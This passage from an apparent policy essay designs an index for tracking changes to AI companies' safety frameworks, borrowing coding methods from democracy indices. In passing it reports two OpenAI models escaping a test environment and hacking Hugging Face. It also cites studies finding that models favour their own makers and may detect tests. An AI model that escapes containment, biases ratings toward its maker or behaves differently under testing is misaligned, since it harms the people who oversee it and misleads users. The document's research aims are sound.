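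The designers should add a company to the index on the first date that it signs the Seoul commitments, publishes a framework, or trains a model large enough to fall under SB 53. A signatory without a framework then appears in the data with only its Seoul commitments. Including only companies that have published a framework would be simpler, but a company could then avoid being rated by publishing nothing.

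xAI shows why the archive also needs a label for drafts. According to Gallagher, it published a framework in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, and a more complete one that August, six months after its deadline. If the archive treats the draft as a full first version, the August text looks like a dramatic strengthening. If it ignores the draft, xAI appears to have published nothing for those six months. Saving the draft and labelling it as one avoids both errors.

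A company should stay in the index even if it withdraws its policy, just as a country stays in a democracy index after it abolishes elections. The company should leave only when it stops developing frontier models, and its earlier rows should remain. If another company buys it, the buyer should inherit its commitments, and coders should check whether the buyer kept them.

### From a daily snapshot to a dated entry

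The routine work has four steps:

1. Once a day, a program saves every document on the list exactly as published, including any PDF that a web page links to. It records the time and a hash, which is a short code calculated from the file. Even a tiny change to the file produces a different hash, so anyone can later check that nobody has altered the saved copy.
2. The program extracts the text and compares it with the previous day's.
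3. A person reads each difference and decides whether it affects only the layout, only the wording, or what the company may do.
4. If the substance may have changed, that person writes a dated entry with the old text, the new text, where the company announced the change and what reason it gave.

The third step is hard to automate. ConductAtlas (2026), an automatic tracker that stores timestamped and hashed snapshots, logged an update on 9 September 2026 in which OpenAI removed a title header and rearranged some links on its Frontier Governance Framework page. The tracker had also logged a new featured article on the page in August and a similar swap in July. None of these three changes, logged in under two months, altered a commitment.

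ConductAtlas correctly labelled all three changes "low severity", but its summary of the August change is misleading. It described the framework as now leading with a "cybersecurity-focused governance piece", when OpenAI had only changed a link to an article. The tracked page has just eight sentences, and the framework itself is a separate PDF. A program that watched only the page could log every new link and miss a complete rewrite of the PDF.

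A company can also delete a commitment because it has fulfilled it. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic archives goals that it has completed or meaningfully modified. One was to build, by January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to find them through its bug bounty. Anthropic reported that it had met the goal on 6 October 2026, and removed it from the roadmap on 19 October. A program that compares versions detects only the deletion, so a person has to record the reason.

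The archive should also keep the differences that the reader in step three sets aside, so that a second reader can recheck a sample and estimate how many real changes the first reader missed.

### How platforms announce their changes

Social media companies were rewriting their terms long before AI companies had safety frameworks, and outsiders have already developed ways to track the changes. Open Terms Archive's *Study* (2026) examined how YouTube, Facebook, LinkedIn and TikTok disclosed policy changes in the United States in late 2025. The researchers found updates using the archive's record of changed texts and press coverage. They then searched news stories, company announcements and user forums to find out when and how each company had told people. They classified each update by how much notice the company gave, which channel it used, and whether users could consent or opt out.

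The first two of these apply directly to AI commitments, but consent doesn't, because the public never agreed to a safety framework. A better third question is whether outsiders had a chance to comment before the change took effect.

The study describes 14 updates, seven of which the companies made without advance notice. For four of those seven, the only disclosure was the changed document itself. LinkedIn did not announce a change about using data for AI training even in the document. Someone who relies on announcements will therefore miss some changes. The proportion in this study may not be typical, because the researchers chose examples that differed in timing and channel to build their classification.

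The study also puts one policy change in the wrong notice category. YouTube announced its use of machine learning to estimate users' ages on 29 July 2025, and the change took effect on 13 August. That is 15 days' notice, but the researchers recorded it as 30 days or more. This mistake would be easy to repeat, so an archive should store both dates and let a program calculate the notice period.

### Two companies' changelogs

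Anthropic's policy versions are fairly easy to collect. Its policy page lists every version since September 2023 with its effective date, and for most of the recent ones it links to a copy with the changes marked (a redline). The policy requires Anthropic to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and to record the differences in a changelog. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also lists the latest changes.

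Even so, the record has gaps. In May 2026 the page had no redline (a copy marked up to show changes) for versions 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0. Version 3.0 is a complete rewrite, so a redline might be mostly crossed-out text, which makes it more necessary to compare the versions carefully, commitment by commitment. The changelog entry for version 3.0 is two sentences long and refers readers to a separate post for the details.

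Anthropic's accounts of the same change also differ. On its web page, it described version 2.1 (March 2025) as "minor updates" that clarified its thresholds, and mentioned a new commitment to reconsider those thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that Anthropic had decided not to keep its commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. For version 3.1, Anthropic wrote on the web page that two clarifications did not significantly change the substance, but in the changelog it listed three points and acknowledged that one involved "some substantive changes". An archivist should therefore save both accounts and rely on neither to determine which changes are substantive.

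OpenAI's 2025 revision shows a more serious omission. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI said it would run its risk evaluations on base models and also on "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector". Fine-tuning is further training for a specific purpose. OpenAI wanted to find out how dangerous a model could become if someone trained it to help with, for example, cyberattacks.

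The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has no such general promise. OpenAI says its tests should approximate what a realistic attacker could get out of the model, and it gives fine-tuning as an example of what to do "if the weights will be released". None of the twelve items in the changelog mentions the removal. In the closest one, OpenAI says it now provides more detail on how it draws out a model's full abilities.

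Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed the change and wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", although he was happy overall to see the framework updated (Fortune, 2025). He said OpenAI no longer requires safety tests of fine-tuned models, which is slightly too broad. The new text still mentions fine-tuning when OpenAI releases a model's weights, and a decision to let customers fine-tune a model can trigger a new assessment. OpenAI also promises to test a version of the model that hardly ever refuses a request on safety grounds, which serves part of the old rule's purpose. But OpenAI no longer has to test a version trained for misuse if it keeps the model on its own servers, so the required testing has narrowed.

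OpenAI's changelog did list two other reductions, the removal of persuasion and a lower priority for safety drills. OpenAI introduced the list with "Key changes include", so it did not claim the list was complete. Zvi Mowshowitz told readers in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* not to rely on the list as a changelog. Coders should not rely on it either, and should compare the full texts before reading the company's list, partly to see what it omits.

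Overall opinions of a revision are a poor substitute for this comparison. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the new version as having "stronger requirements". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, whose author also writes AI Lab Watch, a site that assesses AI companies' safety practices, called the new version "clearly better" but "totally inadequate". Even if all of these judgements are right, OpenAI could still have dropped a specific commitment.

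### What the date of an edit can show

From 14 May 2025, Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard no longer covered threats from sophisticated insiders. Eight days later the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under ASL-3 protections. Anthropic called the change a minor revision. It reasoned that misuse by large numbers of people was more likely to come from a jailbreak than from a stolen model, and that the relatively few employees who could steal a model did not much affect the risk.

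Critics disputed both the reasoning and the size of the change. The exclusion applied to employees with access to systems that process model weights, and outsiders didn't know how many people that was. The timing worried critics more. Anthropic's security might have met the new standard but not the old one, in which case the company would have broken its own rule without the change. Anthropic might also have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too costly to keep up, and outsiders couldn't tell which was true.

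Weakening a rule just before a release can be reasonable, because companies learn most about a risk as they get close to it, and an honest company may well discover only then that the rule is badly designed. A single case can't distinguish this from a company weakening a rule it was about to break, but a large set of dated edits might. If companies are mainly responding to what they learn, some of their late edits should tighten rules, and the share that weaken them should be about the same as at other times. If they are mainly responding to pressure to release, that share should be unusually high shortly before a release.

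This test needs a baseline, because some edits will fall just before a release by chance. If a company releases a model every 60 days, a randomly timed edit has a 50 percent chance of falling in the 30 days before a release. The archive therefore needs release dates as well as edit dates.

Dates can also show that an expected edit did not happen. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, it said it was rewriting the framework after finding that its upcoming model Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold and linked to the April 2025 version of the framework. OpenAI therefore appears to have classified Astra under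 the text it had expected to update first. This is not a breach, because OpenAI wrote only that it expected to make the update, but the sequence is worth recording.

The same case shows why an archivist shouldn't infer too much from a web page. The day after OpenAI announced the rewrite, ConductAtlas found that the company's safety page had stopped featuring the April 2025 framework. Someone watching only that page might have concluded that OpenAI had withdrawn the framework, but the company was still applying it two weeks later.

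### What California requires when a framework changes

SB 53 gives archivists some legal help. Large developers must publish and justify material changes to their frameworks within 30 days, and must review the frameworks at least once a year.

The rule makes it harder to change a framework secretly, but it has three weaknesses as a source of data. The 30 days start when the framework changes, so a company can release a model under the new version and explain the change weeks later. The developer also makes the first judgement about whether a change is material, and a company might consider an edit like OpenAI's fine-tuning one too small to count. Finally, the company has to give a justification, but the law doesn't require it to be a good one.

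The rule may also not cover the documents that matter most. It applies to the framework a developer publishes under the law, and both Anthropic and OpenAI now have a separate document for that purpose. OpenAI (2026) wrote, when announcing its Frontier Governance Framework, that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices beyond what the law requires. If the company weakened one of those extra practices, it could argue that it owed California no explanation. An archive has to track both documents and record which one has legal force.

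California does not appear to have amended the rule on changes in 2026. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI requested other amendments that August. Two of its models had escaped a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and the law's disclosure rules did not cover the incident. OpenAI asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Its request concerned incidents and security, and would not have changed what a company must do when it revises its framework.

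### The existing trackers

Several groups already do part of this work. The Midas Project logs policy changes and violations in Watchtower, which it publishes. It also runs the Seoul Commitment Tracker, which checks whether companies did what they promised at the 2024 summit. AI Lab Watch collects companies' commitments on one page, and METR publishes the comparison of frameworks described earlier.

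| | Watchtower | Seoul Commitment Tracker | AI Lab Watch commitments page | METR comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Major AI companies | The 16 original signatories | Leading AI companies | 12 companies |
| What gets in | Policy changes and violations | Action on the Seoul promises | Commitments the author considers relevant | Published frameworks |
| Logs strengthening? | Possible, but the cases it has publicised are adverse | Only through a better grade | Not as a separate event | Only if a missing element appears |
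| Who rates | Midas Project staff | Midas Project staff | One author | METR staff |
| Corrections | Unclear | Invites feedback | Unclear | Issues revised editions |
| Latest known update | 2026 | February 2025 report | September 2025 | December 2025 |

Watchtower comes closest to what an index needs because it follows events over time and publishes detailed analysis of individual cases. It has found things that the companies did not announce, including that Google apparently offered a new model for a week under its predecessor's evaluations. Its weakness is that it logs changes and violations, so it would not normally include cases where a company kept a commitment that conflicted with a release. Gallagher reports a consistent pattern in which companies weaken or break such commitments, and testing that claim would require those cases too.

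The Seoul Commitment Tracker has the clearest entry rule, since anyone can check who signed. In its announcement, The Midas Project (2025) reported that ten of the sixteen companies had failed to fulfil every part of the commitment by the deadline. That finding is useful, but it covers only one promise on one date. The tracker grades companies against a fixed standard, so a company could weaken its framework considerably and still meet the Seoul terms. The count also omits the four companies that signed later.

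AI Lab Watch's page is valuable for older promises that a company might prefer people to forget. But it depends on one person and was last updated in September 2025, before Anthropic's version 3.0 and OpenAI's framework for regulators. A project meant to catch changes within days needs several staff and years of funding, because a company may rewrite its policy during a gap of a few months in monitoring.

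METR's comparison is the most systematic of the four. It applies the same nine elements to every company and quotes the passages it relies on, so readers can check its work. But it is designed to compare companies at one moment, not to follow one company through time. The December 2025 edition uses Anthropic's version 2.2, which Anthropic replaced two months later. Its summary still contains the phrase "all three policies", apparently left over from an early edition, although the comparison now covers twelve. Such leftovers are harmless in a guide for readers, but an index would need to freeze each edition and date every entry separately.

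An index most needs a complete set of commitments, including those that nobody has changed, but none of the four appears to publish one.

### Why a count of entries is not a rate

Suppose a tracker has logged six weakenings at company A and none at company B. It is tempting to conclude that A is the worse offender. But the number of entries depends on several things besides how readily a company weakens its commitments:

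expected entries = commitments in force × yearly chance of weakening × years watched × chance that the tracker notices

Suppose company A has 60 commitments, company B has 6, and each weakens 10 percent of its commitments a year. The tracker records all of A's changes because A publishes marked-up copies, but only half of B's because B publishes nothing about its changes. After one year, the expected number of entries is 6 for A and 0.3 for B, so A looks twenty times as bad even though both companies weaken their commitments at the same rate.

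Counting revisions would mostly measure how each company likes to edit. Anthropic revised its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, including four times in the five months after version 3.0. OpenAI published its second version in April 2025, sixteen months after its first, and was still using it in September 2026.

A company that deletes all its commitments in one year has none left to weaken in the next, so its count of weakened commitments drops to zero and it seems to have reformed. Counts also ignore the size of a change, so removing a pause commitment counts the same as moving a reporting deadline by a week.

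A better measure takes all the commitments in force on a given date and calculates what share were weaker, stronger or unchanged a year later. Coders count commitments added during the year separately. Someone must first record every commitment in every framework, including the hundreds that may never change. This work is tedious, and no journalist would have a reason to do it, but it supplies the denominator for these shares and lets coders compare a company that rewrites its policy every month with one that does so every two years.

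## Writing the questions and choosing the coders

Comparing two versions of a framework shows what changed, but someone still has to judge how much weaker or stronger the commitment has become. The political scientists at V-Dem face a similar task every year, and more than 5,000 experts have rated countries for them. Their procedure is the best available model, though some of its most laborious parts are needed only because no expert can rate every country.

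### Narrow questions with described answers

V-Dem uses experts only for questions that can't be answered by looking up a fact. In its example, anyone can check whether the law lets a legislature investigate the government, but only someone who knows the country can judge how far the legislature uses that power. The same division works for safety frameworks. A research assistant can record whether a framework sets a threshold for biological weapons, while experts judge how tightly the framework binds the company once a model crosses it.

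V-Dem asks its experts narrow questions, such as whether people unconnected with the government committed violence around an election, rather than how democratic a country is. Experts answer on a scale from 0 to 4, with a description for each number. A 1 means significant violence that was limited in time or place and may have killed a few people. A 3 means a few isolated acts in which nobody died. Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues argue in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* that specific questions and descriptions leave less room for an expert's general mood to affect the answer. They work on V-Dem and were defending it against critics, but the argument is sensible, because an expert who feels gloomy about democracy still has to judge specific facts, such as whether anyone died.

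Good questions take a long time to write. V-Dem's specialists began drafting theirs in 2009 and revised them together over two years. In a 2011 pilot, more than 120 experts tried the questions on twelve countries, an easy one and a hard one from each of six regions. V-Dem rewrote questions in response. A pilot for AI commitments could likewise try the questions on a plainly written framework and a convoluted one.

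V-Dem's experts work independently. According to V-Dem's methodology document, the 2026 dataset averages 5.1 experts per country and topic, against a target of five. V-Dem usually recruits seven or more because some experts never finish. It sometimes misses the target for small countries, and for years before 1900 it has only one or two experts per country. The experts also score their confidence in each rating from 1 to 100, and V-Dem takes this into account when it combines the ratings.

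Seraphine Maerz, a political scientist at the University of Melbourne, points out that the experts don't record the facts behind their scores. A reader who doubts a rating therefore can't check what it was based on. Coders of safety frameworks can easily avoid this problem by copying out the sentence they based their answer on.

### Putting different coders on one scale

Even when each answer option comes with a description, experts may use the scale differently. One may choose "somewhat" where another would choose "not really". This is a serious problem for V-Dem because most of its experts rate a single country. If a strict expert rates one country and a lenient expert rates another, the countries' scores may differ only because one expert is stricter.

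V-Dem's main remedy is the anchoring vignette, a short invented case that many experts rate. Everyone has the same facts about the invented country, so different answers reveal different standards. V-Dem introduced vignettes in 2015–16, with 116 vignettes for 31 questions, and now has them for nearly all the questions its experts answer. Vignettes are optional, and experts who agree to rate them typically get them for a random fifth of the questions. V-Dem rewrites vignettes that experts answer inconsistently.

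V-Dem also asks experts to rate a second country, which it calls bridge coding. About 12 percent have done so, covering 2.5 countries each on average. To link different periods, historians who rate the nineteenth century continue for about twenty years past 1900, so their ratings overlap with those of the experts on the modern period. Since 2020, new recruits who rate recent years have also rated selected earlier ones, typically 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000. All this takes extra time from busy people, and V-Dem says that even its extensive bridge coding doesn't fully solve the problem of comparing countries.

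Experts may also change their old ratings. This lets them correct mistakes, but it is one reason V-Dem's *Download the data* (2026) warns users not to compare scores from different releases of the dataset. An index of AI commitments should also allow corrections, but it should keep the original ratings and publish a complete new history with each edition.

### Freedom House's meetings and Polity's single coder

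At Freedom House, an analyst proposes a score from 0 to 4 on each of 25 questions and then defends the scores at a regional meeting of staff and outside advisers. The final scores are a consensus, and the staff are responsible for any final decisions. Freedom House's *FAQ* reports 134 analysts and 28 advisers for the 2026 edition, which covers 208 countries and territories.

The meetings are good at catching factual mistakes and keeping scores consistent between similar countries, but the scores no longer reflect independent opinions. A senior or persuasive person can sway the group, and a reader who sees only the consensus can't tell how much the participants disagreed at first.

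Freedom House also starts from last year's score. Under its *Freedom in the World Research Methodology* (2025), analysts typically change a score only if something happened during the year to justify it, though they occasionally register gradual changes. This prevents arbitrary changes, but the same approach would be risky for safety frameworks because a company could make five small edits in five years, none large enough to change the score.

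A single coder, Erika Klee Gurr, collected the first Polity data in the mid-1970s, according to *Polity IV Project* (Marshall, Gurr and Jaggers, 2013). She compiled a political chronology of each country from several histories, then checked the periods of major change against written criteria. As the criteria improved, she reviewed and recoded everything three times, consulting the project's founder, Ted Gurr. A small group of researchers later extended the data.

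Using a single coder takes little work and applies one standard to every country. But without a second coder, the only way to tell the coder's habits from the facts is to go back to the histories. The political scientist Mark Lichbach did so for Europe and found that the timing of some minor changes was ambiguous. Polity has since become easier to check, because the Center for Systemic Peace, which runs it, publishes narratives explaining each country's scores from 1946 or independence onwards.

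An index of AI commitments can combine the best parts of these designs. With only about a dozen companies to cover, ten people can each rate everything, as Erika Klee Gurr did. They should rate independently first, then meet to correct factual mistakes, such as an overlooked footnote. The published index should include the ratings from both before and after the meeting.

### A question on pause commitments

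The question below is an example of what coders might answer for every version of every framework.

*A model has reached the most dangerous level that the document describes, and the safeguards for that level are not ready. Must the developer stop training the model?*

| Score | Answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | No. The document says nothing about stopping, or describes no such level. |
| 1 | Optional. The document mentions stopping as a possibility or an aim, in words such as "may" or "will strive to". |
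| 2 | Only in some cases. The developer must stop if a further condition holds, such as being ahead of its rivals. If the evidence on that condition is unclear, it may continue. |
| 3 | Yes, with exceptions. The developer must stop unless an exception applies. If the evidence for the exception is unclear, it must stop. |
| 4 | Yes, always. The developer must stop until the safeguards are ready, and there is no exception. |

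The codebook would add these instructions:

- Rate what the text requires, whatever you expect the company to do.
- Look for exceptions in definitions and footnotes as well as in the main clause.
- Ignore the developer's general right to amend the document, which has its own question.
- Copy out the sentences that decided your answer.
- State your confidence from 1 to 100, and note any other answer that a reasonable reader could give.

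A second question, with the same answer options, would ask about releasing the model. The two need separate scores because some companies give conditions for halting a release but none for halting development.

The boundary between scores of 2 and 3 needs the most care. "Must stop if it leads" and "must stop unless a rival is ahead" can sound almost the same, but when nobody knows who is ahead, only the second requires a stop. Because of this difference, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy would probably score 3 and version 3.0 would probably score 2. Google DeepMind's February 2025 wording, under which its response "may involve" a hold, would score 1.

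These cases shaped the scale, so it naturally separates them. A fairer test would use a framework that didn't shape the scale. Meta's would be a good choice, since its duty to stop depends on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If half the coders give it a 2 and half a 3, the codebook needs another rule.

The scale is also coarse. Anthropic's exception for reckless rivals became much broader between the first and second versions of its policy, yet both versions would score 3. Coders should therefore answer a separate question about how broad the exceptions are.

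An anchoring vignette for the same question could read:

*Company K ranks its models from Level 1 to Level 5. Under its policy, it will suspend training if a model reaches Level 5 before the Level 5 protections are ready. A committee of four executives may let training continue for up to 60 days if it finds that stopping would do more harm than continuing. The committee must record its reasons but need not publish them.*

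A coder who takes the committee's role at face value will probably answer 3. Another may think that four executives can always find a reason to continue, and answer 2 or even 1. The vignette is meant to show how each coder treats an exception that the company controls, so it doesn't need an official right answer. The company in it shouldn't resemble a real one, or coders will rate the real one instead. Each question needs several vignettes, since this one doesn't show where coders draw the line between 0 and 1.

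### Hiding the company and the date

V-Dem can't conceal which country its experts are rating, because they rely on what they know about it. A coder of safety frameworks needs only the text, so the designers can hide who wrote it and when:

1. An editor who doesn't rate anything replaces the names of companies, models, people and internal bodies with neutral ones. "ASL-3" becomes "Level 3", for example. The editor also removes dates, version numbers and changelogs.
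2. A second editor checks that the substance has survived. Replacing "Long-Term Benefit Trust" with "a committee" would hide the fact that this body is separate from management, so "a separate oversight body" is better.
3. Each coder receives all the versions in a different random order.
4. After rating a version, the coder guesses the company and the year.
5. A few versions come round a second time without warning, to show how consistent each coder is.

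Shuffling the versions matters as much as removing the names. A coder who reads a company's versions in order may expect each one to be weaker than the last, but that expectation can't affect the coding if the coder doesn't know which version came first.

Having every coder rate every version largely solves V-Dem's problem of strict and lenient experts. Suppose a coder's strictness lowers all of her ratings by the same amount, *s*. Then:

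rating of new version − rating of old version = (new true value − *s*) − (old true value − *s*) + random error

The *s* cancels, so the difference between her two ratings reflects only the change in the text and random error. This works less well if she is strict about exceptions but generous about vague wording, which is one reason to keep the vignettes.

The coding workload is manageable. If there are 40 versions and 20 questions, each coder gives 800 ratings. At five minutes per rating, that is about 67 hours, or less than two weeks of full-time work.

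Blinding will often fail, however, because many experts have read Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks closely. They would recognise a policy with regular risk reports and a roadmap of non-binding goals even if the editor changed the names. The coders' guesses are useful here, because if coders who identify a version rate it differently from those who don't, knowing the company may be affecting the ratings. The comparison isn't conclusive, since coders who recognise a text may also understand it better.

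Showing coders only the relevant clauses would make the document harder to recognize, but an exception can be hidden in a definition elsewhere, so the editor would have to include every definition and cross-reference the clauses depend on. Recruiting some coders from outside AI policy, such as contract lawyers, would also help because they are less likely to know the texts.

Blinding is impractical for questions about conduct. Evidence on whether a company tested a particular model before release will usually identify the company, so coders should answer these questions after they finish rating the texts.

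### Who should rate the companies

V-Dem has considered more than 30,000 people over the years to recruit its about 5,000 experts. Far fewer people know safety frameworks well, and many have worked for the rated companies, taken funding connected to them or campaigned against them. Some have more than one kind of tie. Steven Adler, for example, worked on safety at OpenAI and now publicly criticizes some of its decisions.

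V-Dem avoids coders whom powerful actors could threaten or reward. A close association with a political party or senior official, even in the past, is grounds for disqualification. When V-Dem can't find enough impartial experts, it looks for people with differing views. An index of AI companies needs a more detailed rule, because one this strict would exclude many of the people who understand how frameworks work in practice.

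Every coder should declare, for each rated company, any job, shares, contract, grant or job application in the past five years, and any close relative who works there. They should also declare any public campaigning, lawsuits and open letters. Anyone who currently has a financial interest in a rated company, or is paid to campaign against one, should not join the panel. Excusing them from one company's documents isn't enough, because the organisers would have to reveal which documents those were, and because someone who holds shares in one company also has an interest in how its rivals score.

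The index should allow coders with past ties to AI companies or their critics, but balance them. A panel of twelve might include four former employees of AI companies, four people from groups that criticise the companies, and four with neither background, such as lawyers or aviation safety regulators. Balance doesn't guarantee an accurate average. If critics are too harsh by one point and former employees too lenient by half a point, equal numbers of each still leave a bias. The index should therefore publish each group's average and show whether its conclusions depend on the mix of coders.

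The index's designers would be wrong to assume which way each group of coders leans. V-Dem surveys its experts about their backgrounds and opinions, and has found only one trait that consistently predicts their ratings. Experts from the country they rate are harsher than foreigners. Former employees of an AI company may also be harsher on it than outsiders.

V-Dem keeps its experts' identities secret, partly to protect people in repressive countries and partly because some governments have an incentive to influence the ratings. Freedom House lists its analysts by name in *Freedom in the World 2026*. Secrecy makes coders harder to pressure, while publishing names lets readers look for conflicts of interest. An AI index could publish the panel's names and declarations of interest, and release the individual ratings under code numbers. With only twelve coders, it would have to leave out details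 that let readers match a coder to a code number.

Coders will leave, sometimes to join the companies they rate. Someone who accepts such a job should leave the panel at once, and the index should mark their past ratings and report the results with and without them. The index should replace no more than about a third of the panel in a year. Each new coder should rate all the old versions before rating any new ones. V-Dem can ask its new coders to rate only a sample of past years, but a framework from 2023 is as easy to read now as it was then. The index should also pay all its coders the same proper fee, with no money from the rated companies.

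### Language models as coders

Language models would be much cheaper. Denney and DiGiuseppe (*JEV versus LLMs*, 2026) paid about one to fourteen cents per thousand ratings in October 2026, mostly for short texts. Several recent studies have tested how good such ratings are.

Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, gave two models V-Dem's own questions about 171 countries. The average correlation with V-Dem's published ratings was 0.64 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.50 for Meta's Llama 3.1, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. But ratings can correlate highly with V-Dem's and still be consistently higher or lower. GPT-4o rated countries 0.28 points lower than V-Dem on average, and Llama rated them 0.5 points higher. Both models came close to V-Dem's ratings where its experts agreed with one another, and differed most where the experts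 disagreed. Averaging the two models' ratings reduced the difference from V-Dem to about 0.1, but only because the models happened to differ from it in opposite directions.

Denney and DiGiuseppe repeated the test with newer models. JEV, a commercial model that chooses from a fixed list of answers, reached 0.68. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna reached 0.63, and the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B reached 0.59. These are small or mid-priced models, so the strongest ones might do better. But V-Dem's ratings were public before any of the three finished training, so the models may have partly memorized them. All three did worse on ratings that had changed since the previous year, which matter most for detecting a decline.

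In both tests, the models answered from memory, given only a country's name. Coding a framework means reading a text, which models do better. When Denney and DiGiuseppe had the three newer models place 18 British party manifestos on economic and social scales, the models' scores correlated with expert ratings at 0.92 to 0.98. But each score averaged many sentences, so individual mistakes could cancel out, whereas a pause commitment may depend on a single footnote.

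In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) independently classified 100 short texts from each of 14 political science studies, using the same codebooks as 13 language models. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. On the seven tasks where the three researchers agreed best, their agreement with each other averaged 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an agreement with them of between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven, the researchers' agreement fell to 0.28, and the same models' agreement with them was between 0.29 and 0.44. The researchers had no training or practice round, so a trained team would probably have agreed more closely and set a higher benchmark for the models.

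When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one vague codebook, agreement among the three of them rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached similar levels. Two of the weaker models did worse with the longer instructions. The models disagreed most on the texts that divided the researchers. The designers of an index could therefore run several models on a draft codebook and fix the questions they disagree on before paying any experts.

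The result for AI policy documents is less encouraging. In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026), a model scored how closely such documents matched on various themes. Its scores differed from human scores by one to two points on a five-point scale, though the human raters largely agreed with one another. Anthropic's versions 2.2 and 3.0 differ by only one point on the pause question above.

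For now, models should assist the human coders but not assign codes themselves. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), a study of insurance policies, three people coded each item from the same evidence, while models found sources and checked for inconsistencies. The coders discussed their disagreements and settled any that remained in favour of the more conservative code. An index of weakening shouldn't default to the conservative code, because that would push every doubtful case in the same direction. Maerz has proposed a similar role for models at V-Dem, where they would supply background information with references for the experts to verify.

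A model with public weights could also serve as a fixed point of comparison. People's standards drift over the years, but anyone can run the same saved model on a framework from 2023 and one from 2030. Researchers would still need to check its ratings against people's. Adding more models doesn't remove this need, because models trained on much of the same text can share a bias, as *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) warns. Blinding may not help much either, since the models' training data may include both the well-known frameworks and the arguments about them.

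### When a model rates its own maker

Almost every company that makes a capable language model would also be in the index. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested whether models are more favourable about their own makers. In the study, 21 models from seven companies discussed 206 negative news stories about those companies, and other models graded how favourable each answer was. The study then measured how much more favourable each company's models were about their own maker, after allowing for some models being more favourable about every company and some stories being worse than others.

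On a scale where 0 means no loyalty and 1 means total loyalty, xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Finke and Casper found no favouritism in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. Among the four companies with a clear effect, the newest models showed the least favouritism. That may be real progress, or newer models may be better at detecting tests.

Other evidence also varies by model. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models read a post that tagged a company, then estimated the chance that language models would lead to human-level AI. Two of OpenAI's models did not change their estimates when the post tagged OpenAI, while Google's Gemini lowered its estimates when the post tagged Google. What a model is told about its own identity can also matter. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that in 20 of 24 tests, GPT-4o and a Gemini model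 favoured the job candidate or software that matched the identity they had been given.

Hiding the author may reduce favouritism. The models that graded the answers in Finke and Casper's study weren't told which company's model had written each one, and they showed no favouritism. But a famous safety framework is much easier to trace to its maker than a chatbot's answer, so hiding the author might not work for an index.

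The designers can measure favouritism directly by having several companies' models rate every version in a trial that doesn't count towards the scores:

favouritism = (model's rating of its maker − other models' rating of that maker) − (model's rating of the other companies − other models' rating of those companies)

If a model rates its maker 0.6 points higher than other models do, and rates other developers 0.4 points higher, its favouritism is 0.2 points. Subtracting the second difference corrects for models that rate every developer highly. Even a model with zero favouritism should not help coders with its own maker's documents, because the next version may behave differently.

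## Measuring disagreement and combining coders' ratings

If twelve coders rate 40 versions of safety frameworks on 20 questions, they produce 9,600 ratings. Combining these into one score per version and question requires a statistical method, but no method can produce reliable scores for a question that coders answer almost at random, so it makes sense to measure the coders' agreement first.

### Krippendorff's alpha

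Inter-coder reliability is how much coders who rate the same material independently agree, beyond what chance would produce. The percentage of identical ratings is a poor measure of it. If nine in ten ratings on a question are 3s and the rest are 2s, two coders who picked ratings at random in those proportions would still agree 82 percent of the time.

Krippendorff's alpha, which Nakamura and colleagues used to compare language models with people, corrects for this:

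α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, the average difference between two coders' ratings of the same version. D_e is the disagreement expected by chance, the average difference between any two ratings in the data, from any version. On a scale from 0 to 4, a simple way to measure a difference is to square it, so that a gap of three points counts nine times as much as a gap of one. Alpha falls below 0 if two ratings of the same version differ more, on average, than two ratings picked at random.

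In the invented example below, two coders rate five versions on two questions.

| Version | Question 1: coders A and B | Squared difference | Question 2: coders A and B | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 3 | 0 | 3, 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2, 3 | 1 | 2, 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | 0 | 3, 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 4, 4 | 0 | 3, 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 0, 1 | 1 | 2, 3 | 1 |
| Observed disagreement | | 0.4 | | 0.4 |
| Expected disagreement | | 3.911 | | 0.356 |
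| Alpha | | 0.898 | | −0.125 |

The observed disagreement is the average of the five squared differences. The expected disagreement is the average squared difference across all 45 possible pairs of the ten ratings on a question.

The coders agree equally often on both questions, but alpha is high for the first and below zero for the second. On question 2 the versions hardly vary, and coder B gave all of them a 3, so the ratings provide no evidence that the coders can tell strict versions from lax ones. Safety frameworks are likely to vary this little because companies borrow from one another. Researchers often look for an alpha of at least 0.8 and accept 0.67 for tentative conclusions. Applying these cut-offs mechanically would throw out sound questions on which most companies score the same. The index should publish the percentage of identical ratings next to alpha, and test doubtful questions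 on more varied material, such as vignettes.

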